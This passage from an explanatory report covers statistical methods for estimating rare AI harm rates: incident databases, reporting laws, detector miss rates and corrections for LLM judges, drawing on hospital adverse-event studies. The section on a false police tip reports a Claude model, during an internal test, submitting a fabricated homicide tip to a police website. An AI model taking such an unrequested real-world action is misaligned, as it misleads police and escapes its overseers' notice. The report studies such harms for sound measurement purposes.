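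For the same year, the AI Incident Database had only 12 matches, but they covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users and one about harmful chatbot characters. Counting entries therefore gives a very different trend from counting the harms described in them.

### What companies have to report

Hospitals and other regulated industries have some legal duties to report harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a similar system for AI, so that governments could learn about harms that appear only after release. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the existing laws in May 2026 and found them narrow:

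- The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems and the general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Reports about the two kinds of system go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of developers. It covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and doesn't require public disclosure.
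- New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027.

They found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents. The California law would not normally cover a case in which a user is poisoned after following a chatbot's advice, because a single poisoning does not count as a catastrophe.

Wider reporting duties would help, but hospitals don't always meet the ones they have. The Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* is about injuries the hospitals already knew about (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare). AI companies, like hospitals, would have to detect a harm before they could report it.

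### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. WPXI's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

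The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"...* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

The police had received the false tip, but it was in a spam folder, and they couldn't have told from the message that an AI wrote it. Anthropic, which had run the model, took more than two months to detect the problem and tell the police. A study of harmful replies to users would also have missed the tip, however good its raters were, because no user was involved. To count such cases, a developer has to review what its models do in tests and internal work as well as in customers' conversations.

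The consequences seem to have been small. But if a company can overlook a message to the police from its own test, it could also overlook less obvious actions, and we can't tell from one case how many go unnoticed.

### Searching the conversations

Developers don't have to wait for reports of harm, because they can run a detector over the conversations on their own systems. People can easily check the conversations it flags to see how many flags are wrong. Measuring how much harm it misses is harder, because the missed cases are scattered among a vast number of unflagged conversations.

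The solution is to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. In a similar check by Unbeck and colleagues, physicians re-read every tenth record in which the nurses had found no possible adverse event. The physicians also looked for additional injuries in the records that the nurses had passed on to them. The two checks added nine injuries to the trigger team's count and none to the Harvard team's.

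Suppose a developer runs a detector on a million conversations. It flags 1,000, and raters confirm that 600 of these are harmful. The raters then read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from the 999,000 that were not flagged and find two that are harmful. At that rate of 0.1 percent, the detector missed about 1,000 harmful conversations. It therefore found roughly 600 of 1,600, or 38 percent.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two conversations. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 120 missed cases to about 3,600. Even if the raters had found no harm in the 2,000 conversations, the developer could not have ruled out around 1,500 missed cases, more than twice as many as the raters had confirmed. A developer needs a large sample of unflagged conversations before it can say that its detector misses little harm.

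In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people each week, with some people in both groups.

OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI didn't publish the share of cases its system misses or the share of its flags that are wrong, so readers can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low, or correct them. It warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

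These figures count users at risk, not harmful replies. They include a man who tells ChatGPT that he plans to kill himself, even if the reply leads him to call his brother, but they miss a woman who shows no distress when ChatGPT suggests a dangerous dose of a drug to her.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to measuring what the AI did. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of Claude.ai conversations. They calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, which again measures users at risk.

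The rate may not apply to other chatbots, because it depends on what people use Claude for. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, which posed minimal risk. If those conversations posed no risk, the rate among the others would be 0.076 / 0.6, or about 0.13 percent. A companion app that nobody uses for programming could have a higher overall rate than Claude even if it responded to personal conversations in the same way.

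### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete count of harms would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because the number of people using them is also growing. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened. The number of incidents in a database depends on exposure and on two other things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms recorded

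Suppose the number of incidents recorded in the database rises from 10 to 40 in a year. The harm per use may still have halved, if use of the system tripled and journalists became about 2.7 times as likely to report each case (0.5 × 3 × 2.7 ≈ 4).

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to separate these quantities. An analyst starts with a question in four parts, which form the acronym SORT.

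| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks help with thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | One calendar year |

The first two parts define the exposure and the third defines the harm. Changing any part changes the question. If the subject were teenagers and the risk event were suicide, the answer would be a number of deaths.

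The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are also lacking, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The number of harms recorded in incident databases is a minimum for the true number.

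Finally, the analyst classifies the trend:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Total harm can still rise under a "mitigating" trend if use grows faster than safety improves. If the analyst can't tell from the data which trend applies, they label the question unclassifiable. This happened with AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and victims seldom report the failed ones.

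### From 2.4 million to 4 million

Mengesha and colleagues applied the framework to the question about self-harm. No source had counted these conversations, so they combined several:

1. They estimated the number of people in the US who used chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services, and the share of its users who are American. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
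2. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's figures for successive models, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, in 20 percent in August and September, and in 8 percent from October.
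4. They multiplied the conversations by these failure rates, month by month, and added up the results.

They concluded that harmful conversations had risen from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Because exposure had tripled, the share of conversations that were harmful had fallen from 60 percent to about 33 percent, so they classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their model gave a 59 percent chance that the trend was mitigating, 32 percent that it was unclassifiable and 10 percent that it was escalating.

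### Testing the estimate

The failure rates are the weakest part. They come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which it selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI says these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." Mengesha and colleagues note several other problems with the figures but still apply the rates to every conversation about suicide, including easy ones where a user asks for a hotline number.

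If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the hard tests, the number of harmful conversations would be 240,000 in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. Nothing in the published data rules this out, and the higher figures could easily be ten times too high.

If the estimates for both years are off by the same factor, the increase would still be about 1.7-fold, so the trend is more reliable than either estimate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel out. But the bias is stable only if newer models improved as much in ordinary conversations as in hard ones. A developer that trains its models on difficult cases could improve them much more there than elsewhere.

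The size of the improvement is uncertain even on hard conversations. Going from a 60 percent failure rate to 8 percent is a reduction of 87 percent, but clinicians who compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a reduction of only 52 percent. If GPT-4o failed 60 percent of the time, the new model's failure rate would be about 29 percent. Using that rate from August onward raises the 2025 total to roughly 5 million. The share of conversations that went badly would still have fallen, but to a little over 40 percent instead of 33 percent.

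The yearly totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. A rough reconstruction from the published inputs gives about 640,000 harmful conversations in July and about 130,000 in December. On these assumptions, harm rose until the summer and then fell by about 80 percent, even though the total for the year was higher than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. Shorter periods would help, but only if companies published figures more often.

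The exposure estimate applies a single figure, 0.15 percent from October 2025, to every week of both years and to every chatbot. The threefold rise therefore reflects growth in the number of users, and it would be wrong if people had become more willing to discuss suicide with chatbots. Users of companion apps may discuss it more often than users of ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used service.

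The estimate also counts bad responses, not injuries. OpenAI tests whether a response fully complies with its guidelines, and a response can fall short without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. But the 0.15 percent includes only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, so the estimate leaves out those who merely hint at either.

OpenAI could replace the weakest assumption by having clinicians grade a random sample of ordinary conversations in which users mention suicide. It would need to include some conversations that its detector had not flagged, and to repeat the process for each new model.

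## How do rating errors distort a harm rate, and what corrects them?

Missed harms lower a reported rate, and false alarms increase it. When harm is rare, raters have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a harm, so the reported rate is usually too high.

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are harmful. A rater flags 90 percent of the harmful outputs (the sensitivity) and passes 99 percent of the harmless ones (the specificity).

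| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is 1.09 percent, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8 percent of the flags are real. The general formula is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In this example, that gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089.

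If the rater's sensitivity fell from 90 to 45 percent, the observed rate would fall only from 1.09 to 1.04 percent. If specificity rose from 99 to 99.9 percent, the observed rate would drop to 0.19 percent. Walter and Irwig (1988) likewise conclude in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that specificity errors usually bias a rate more than sensitivity errors do.

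One remedy that takes little extra work is to have a second rater check every flagged output. If the second rater is equally good and makes mistakes independently, about 810 harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones remain flagged. The observed rate falls to 0.091 percent, and 89 percent of the remaining flags are correct. The gain is smaller if both raters misjudge the same outputs.

The same rater would undercount harm if it were common. False alarms and misses balance when

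true rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this rater, false positives and missed cases cancel out when the true rate is 0.01 / 0.11, or 9.1 percent. For the typical physician in the study by Forster and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 64 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, they cancel out at about 32 percent. Nearly half of the cases in that study were true adverse events, well above that rate, so a single reviewer would have reported too few.

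### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows a rater's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards and colleagues, 2026) explains how epidemiologists can combine it with corrections for other kinds of bias. In the example above, the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

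*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that take audio input, tested an LLM judge against people who labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but also 43 of the 314 they considered safe, so its sensitivity was 98.4 percent and its specificity 86.3 percent. If this judge flagged 20 percent of a new batch, the corrected rate would be (0.20 + 0.863 − 1) / 0.847, or about 7.4 percent.

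*SARSteer* treats the judge's uncorrected rates as upper bounds because nearly all of the judge's mistakes were false alarms. That is reasonable for most rates, but with these error rates the judge would undercount unsafe responses if they made up more than about 89 percent of all responses.

The correction works badly when harm is rare, because a tiny error in the estimated specificity can be larger than the harm rate. In the first example, the observed rate was 1.089 percent and the true specificity was 99 percent. The table shows the result of slightly misjudging the specificity.

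| Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

One mistake gives a negative harm rate, which is impossible, and the other doubles the true rate. The developer would need human labels for about 38,000 harmless outputs to know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points (with 95 percent confidence). Few developers will pay for that many labels, and even with them the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.21 percent.

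Researchers often replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge's specificity was 96.8 percent, so any observed rate below 3.2 percent became zero. But that specificity was estimated from only 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the judge got three wrong, so its real false alarm rate could plausibly have been 1 to 9 percent. A corrected rate of zero means that the judge can't distinguish the true rate from zero, so it doesn't prove that nothing happened.

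A judge that misses most failures can make the measured rate far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge for agents that carry out transactions with customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No formula can estimate missed failures from zero flags, so only human labels could show how many failures that batch contained. If such a judge flagged 10 percent of cases in a batch, the true rate might be 29 to 56 percent. This range is only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because the researchers measured the judge's sensitivity on kinds of failure and applied it to individual turns of a conversation.

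Specificity also depends on which harmless cases are in the sample. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector flagged harmless activity more than three times as often when the activity resembled an attack as when it was ordinary. A developer who measures specificity on recipe requests will overestimate it for medication questions, so the corrected harm rate will still include many false alarms.

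### Why noise inflates a rare outcome

Reviewers can overestimate a rate even if they are as likely to rate a case too low as too high. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) showed this for preventable deaths in hospital. They examined published and unpublished studies, in most of which one to three physicians reviewed each death, and used the studies' data to simulate how far the estimates could be wrong.

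One study found that when three reviewers rate each death and the majority decides whether it was preventable, the estimated rate of preventable deaths can be 50 to 100 percent higher than the rate from a much more reliable measurement, such as one that uses 50 reviewers per death. If the more reliable rate were 2 percent, three reviewers could report 3 or 4 percent. The reliability of the three reviewers' average rating was about 0.45, which implies about 0.21 for one reviewer.

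The reason is that far more cases lie below a high cut-off than above it. Suppose reviewers rate the preventability of 1,000 deaths from 0 to 100, and a hospital counts every death rated above 50. Perfect reviewers would rate 980 deaths at 30 and 20 deaths at 60, so the hospital would count 20. Now suppose real reviewers have a 10 percent chance of rating a death 30 points too high and the same chance of rating it 30 points too low.

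With one reviewer per death, about 98 of the 980 non-preventable deaths are wrongly rated above the cut-off, and only 2 of the 20 preventable deaths are wrongly rated below it, so the hospital counts 116 preventable deaths instead of 20. Using the majority rating of three reviewers reduces the error, because two of them have to make the same mistake, but the hospital still counts about 47.

Hayward and colleagues warn that this overestimation generally occurs when the true rate is below 20 percent and the measurement has low to moderate reliability. Most harm rates for AI systems are well below 20 percent, and many of the human ratings used to estimate them are no more reliable than the physicians' ratings.

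Better statistics can remove much of the excess without dozens of reviewers. The usual approach is to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between cases, and then move each case's rating toward the average accordingly:

adjusted rating = average of all cases + reliability × (case's rating − average of all cases)

In the British study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, the average preventability rating was 17.5 and the reliability of a single review was 0.27. If one reviewer rated a death 60, its adjusted rating would be 17.5 + 0.27 × 42.5, or about 29. Nine reviewers would have to give it an average rating of 60 for the adjusted rating to exceed 50.

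Their own model is more sophisticated but has the same effect. Because the most extreme ratings were mostly noise, the adjustment narrowed the middle half of the British ratings from a range of 3 to 28 to a range of 7 to 18, while the median barely changed.

### Counting probabilities instead of cases

Even with perfectly reliable reviewers, a cut-off can miss many preventable deaths, as in the earlier example of 100 patients who each had a 15 percent chance of surviving with better care. A cut-off can also count too many. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticized a British plan to count a death as avoidable if reviewers thought it was more than 50 percent likely to have been preventable. They imagined two groups of 100 deaths.

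| Chance that each death was preventable | Deaths counted with a 50% cut-off | Deaths that better care would have prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 |

Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the hospital would count all 200 deaths, and at 70 percent it would count none. Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommend keeping each reviewer's probability and multiplying the average by the number of deaths. This gives the right count for both groups, and random errors in the probabilities tend to cancel out.

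The reported rate of preventable deaths depends on how the ratings are summarized. In the Canadian study by Kobewka and colleagues, a statistical model labeled 8.4 percent of deaths "possibly preventable," but only about 2.7 percent of the ratings were above 50 out of 100, and the average rating was 5.7. Any of these figures could appear in a headline about preventable deaths, although the largest is about three times the smallest.

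However, averaging raters' probabilities gives an accurate harm rate only if the probabilities are right on average, and physicians are poor at estimating them. The risk of overestimating harm is greater for AI outputs because so many are harmless. If raters cautiously gave each of a million harmless outputs a 2 percent chance of harm, the estimate would include 20,000 harms that never occurred. Developers therefore need to check raters' probabilities against more thorough reviews. If the probabilities are accurate, a panel of experts should find harm in about one in five of the outputs that raters considered 20 percent likely to be harmful.

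### How many raters does each output need?

The formula given earlier for the reliability of averaged reviews, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives about 0.53 for three raters if a single review has a reliability of 0.27. To plan a study, it helps to turn the formula around:

raters needed = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

Here r is the reliability of one rating. For a target reliability of 0.8, r = 0.27 gives 10.8, so each case needs 11 raters. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists' ratings of mental health responses had reliabilities of 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the question, so a developer would need 10 to 41 psychiatrists per response to reach the same target.

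Improving the instructions may take less work than adding raters. If better guidelines and practice raised r from 0.27 to 0.5, four raters would be enough, as long as they still noticed all the important harms.

A developer who needs an overall average rather than a judgment of each output should usually rate more outputs, with fewer ratings of each. With a budget for 1,100 ratings and r = 0.27, rating 1,100 outputs once each gives a margin of error about half as wide as rating 100 outputs 11 times each. The outputs must go to many raters at random, or one strict rater could shift the result. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, and say that random assignment rules out having each hospital's own staff review its deaths.

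Some outputs still need several ratings so that the developer can estimate r. The developer also has to average the scores or adjust them for unreliability, because counting single ratings above a cut-off would bring back the problem that Hayward and colleagues found.

### Three raters and no answer key

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires knowing the right answers for at least some outputs. When nobody knows them, three independent raters may be enough to estimate both the harm rate and the raters' errors. Three yes-or-no ratings can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' shares must add up to 100 percent, they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true harm rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

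This is the idea behind the latent class models that Forster and Kobewka used. Walter and Irwig illustrate it with chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers checked the X-rays for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. At least two of them saw it in 76 men, or 4.5 percent, but the model estimated a true rate of 5.4 percent. The readers reported thickening in only 1 to 3.5 percent of men without it but missed 24 to 36 percent of true cases, so the majority vote probably undercounted. We can't be sure, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1 to 10 percent.

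The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. LLM judges from one company could also make the same mistakes as each other, and adding more of them would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. With four or more raters, researchers can test whether the ratings fit the assumption, although the test may miss violations of it.

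### Choosing which outputs to read

A random sample wastes much of the raters' time when harm is rare. Of 2,000 outputs with a harm rate of 0.2 percent, about four will be harmful. Developers can instead sample risky outputs at a higher rate and give each one less weight when they calculate the overall harm rate.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 concern suicide or medication. Raters read 1,000 of those 2,000 and find 50 harmful. They also read 1,000 of the other 98,000 and find one harmful.

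The raw rate is 51 out of 2,000, or 2.6 percent, which is far too high because half of the sample came from the risky group. To correct it, each output has to count for all the outputs it represents. A risky output represents 2 outputs and an ordinary one represents 98:

estimated harmful outputs = 50 × 2 + 1 × 98 = 198, or about 0.2 percent of 100,000

The single harmful output from the ordinary group contributes almost half of the estimate. The estimate would have been 0.1 percent if raters had found none there, and 0.3 percent if they had found two. This design gives a precise rate for the risky group, but its overall rate is no more precise than one from 2,000 outputs chosen at random from both groups combined.

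If the estimated rates for the two groups are correct, reading about 250 risky outputs and 1,750 ordinary ones would give the most precise estimate of the overall rate, with a margin of error about a fifth narrower. The risky group would still be heavily oversampled, since it makes up only 2 percent of all outputs.

An automatic detector can sort the outputs, but raters must also read some of those it doesn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label only outputs that an automatic judge had flagged, then multiplied the measured success rate of attacks on models by the share of flags that were correct. This corrects for false alarms but still omits every harm the judge missed.

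Weighting is also better than discarding data to make a sample look realistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* first discarded attacks until they were suitably rare. Keeping all the data and using weights instead made the interval for one detector less than half as wide.

### When raters find no harm

A sample with no harmful outputs doesn't show that the harm rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding no harm in 3,000 random outputs would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 percent. Rates above 0.1 percent are therefore hard to reconcile with the result. This leads to the rule of three:

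upper 95% limit when no harm is found ≈ 3 / number of outputs read

The rule holds only if raters never miss harm. If they catch only half of it, the limit doubles, to about 0.2 percent for 3,000 outputs. Even with perfect raters, a developer would have to review three million outputs to show that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million.

The outputs must also be independent, and often they aren't. If the 3,000 outputs are ten responses to each of 300 prompts, a model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again. The effective number of outputs is

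effective sample = outputs / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and c is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If c is 0.5, the 3,000 outputs are worth only about 545, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.55 percent. The same applies to many messages from one user.

A developer can allow for clustering with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original one and measures how much the result varies. Each new sample must consist of whole clusters, such as all the messages from a randomly chosen user. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers 10,000 times, and varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time so that the interval also reflected uncertainty about them. The bootstrap is useless when raters have found no harm, because every new sample will also contain none.

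When harms are very rare, reading enough outputs to measure them becomes impractical. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that halving the failure rate doubles the number of labeled outputs needed for the same relative precision. The researchers would have needed a few hundred thousand outputs to tell whether extra training had made one model's security failures rarer. Instead, they measured failures under conditions that made them common and extrapolated to normal conditions. The result was within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, though this was partly luck.

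*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful outputs often enough to study. It then estimates the original model's harm rate by weighting each output by how much less likely the original is to produce it. If a fifth of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and the original is a thousandth as likely to produce each of those, the original's harm rate is about 0.02 percent. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on an LLM judge to recognize the harmful outputs.

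### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

An LLM judge can rate every output, while people can label only a small subset. Several recent papers test ways to combine the judge's ratings with the human labels. They mostly measure how often a model's answers are correct or how often people prefer them to another model's, but the same mathematics applies to harm rates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about both the outputs and the judge's error rates. Its simulation used a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, 1,000 outputs, and 200 human labels. The usual 95 percent intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals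 contained it about 95 percent of the time.

They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate more directly, by adding the average difference between people and the judge:

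corrected rate = judge's rate on unlabeled outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on labeled outputs)

Suppose the judge flags 4.0 percent of the unlabeled outputs. In a random labeled subset, it flags 4.1 percent and people find harm in 2.5 percent. The corrected rate is 4.0 + (2.5 − 4.1) = 2.4 percent. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge's ratings, from full weight when the judge is good to none when it is useless, in which case the estimate uses only the human labels.

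Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as labels. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random subsets, aiming for intervals that contain the true win rate 90 percent of the time.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true rate | Width of the interval |
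|---|---|---|
| No correction | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and models | Not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible win rates, so PPI++ was clearly better here. But PPI++ needs labels from a random sample of the outputs being judged, or from a sample with known selection probabilities. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate in the labeled set differs from the rate in the outputs being judged. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays accurate even then, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers software for labeled sets that oversample some groups or contain clusters.

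A judge's error rates often differ between the models it rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected ratings put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, far more than the true 4.8.

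Fiedler recommends publishing a score for the judge, equal to its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, separately for each model and with a confidence interval. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. When the score is low, or differs greatly between models, researchers should make weaker claims instead of looking for a correction that gives a more convenient answer.

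None of these experiments tested a harm as rare as 0.1 percent. The lowest true rate in the simulations by Chen and colleagues was 10 percent. The judge at the start of this discussion had 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. For that judge and a true rate of 0.1 percent, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues implies that the Rogan-Gladen correction would need about 13 times as many human labels as having people label a random sample. The correction would become the better choice only if the judge's specificity were above about 99.93 percent, so that false alarms were rarer than harm.

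All of these methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If the labelers' specificity is 99 percent, the corrected rate will still include false alarms, but they will be the labelers' instead of the judge's.

### A procedure for estimating a rare harm

For rare harms, the judge is more useful for deciding what people should read than for producing the rate itself. A developer could proceed as follows:

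1. Define the harm, the unit and the period before anyone reads an output.
2. Have several raters independently label a pilot sample. Use their disagreements to improve the guidelines, then calculate how many raters each output needs.
3. Run the LLM judge on all conversations and sort them into three bands: flagged, borderline and clear.
4. Draw a random sample from each band, and record every conversation's chance of selection. Don't show raters the judge's verdict.
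5. Have other raters check every conversation that the first rater considers harmful, and a random sample of those the first rater passes.
6. Multiply the share of harmful conversations in each band by the band's size, and add up the results.
7. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole users. Use the rule of three for any band in which raters found no harm.
8. Publish the judge's raw rate, the corrected rate, the interval and the counts for each band. Collect new labels whenever the model or the judge changes.

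The table shows how this might work for a million conversations, each from a different user, if raters' final decisions are correct.

| Band | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 800 |
| Borderline | 90,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 180 |
| Clear | 900,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 900 |

The best estimate is 980 harmful conversations, or about 0.1 percent. Raters found no harm in the conversations they read from the clear band, but the upper limit for that band is 900 harmful conversations, which would nearly double the estimate. If raters read another 3,000 conversations from the band and still found no harm, that limit would fall to 450. Reading more flagged conversations wouldn't lower it.

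## How can the harm rates of two models be compared?

Two teams measured how often hospital care injured patients in 1992, one in Australia and the other in Utah and Colorado. They reviewed similar numbers of records, and both used a two-stage review like Harvard's. The Australian team found adverse events in 16.6 percent of admissions and the American team in 2.9 percent.

From these rates, Australian hospitals look nearly six times as dangerous. Thomas and other investigators from both studies compared their methods and found five important differences:

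- Australian nurses passed on any record that mentioned a link to an earlier admission, while American nurses applied time limits that depended on the patient's age.
- Australian physicians needed less confidence that care had caused the injury.
- Two physicians reviewed each Australian case, but only one reviewed each American case.
- The Australians counted every adverse event associated with the admission, while the Americans counted only those that belonged in an annual rate.
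- The Australians included some types of event that the Americans left out.

When the investigators reanalyzed the Australian data with the American methods, the Australian rate became 10.6 percent and the American rate 3.2 percent. Australia's rate was still more than three times as high.

To explain the rest, *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II* (Runciman, Webb and colleagues, 2000) compared the injuries by severity.

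| Result of the injury | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.3% of admissions | 0.3% |
| Major disability | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Minor disability | 8.4% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the remaining gap came from minor injuries, and it was concentrated in certain types of event. Runciman and colleagues sorted the injuries into 98 types and found no significant difference for 38 of them. For another 33, the Australian study had seven times as many injuries.

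Runciman and colleagues suggest that the American reviewers more often left out certain kinds of problem, and that the two countries had different thresholds for admitting and discharging patients. They considered each team's biases appropriate to its study's aims, which also differed. A reviewer looking for anything a hospital could improve might count a brief rash that a reviewer looking for serious injuries would ignore. Runciman and colleagues found no definite difference in the quality of care.

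Two AI developers could easily run into the same problem. If their models have similar rates of severe harm but very different rates of mild harm, the most likely explanation is that one developer's raters are stricter. Comparing severe harms first reduces this problem, but it requires larger samples because severe harms are rare.

### Ranking 160 identical hospitals

Even when everyone uses the same method, chance can make equally safe hospitals look very different. Abel and Lyratzopoulos opposed the British plan to rank hospitals by avoidable deaths partly for this reason. Reviewers would examine 2,000 deaths a year from about 160 hospitals, which is 12 or 13 per hospital. If about 5 percent of deaths were preventable, they would find, on average, fewer than one preventable death per hospital.

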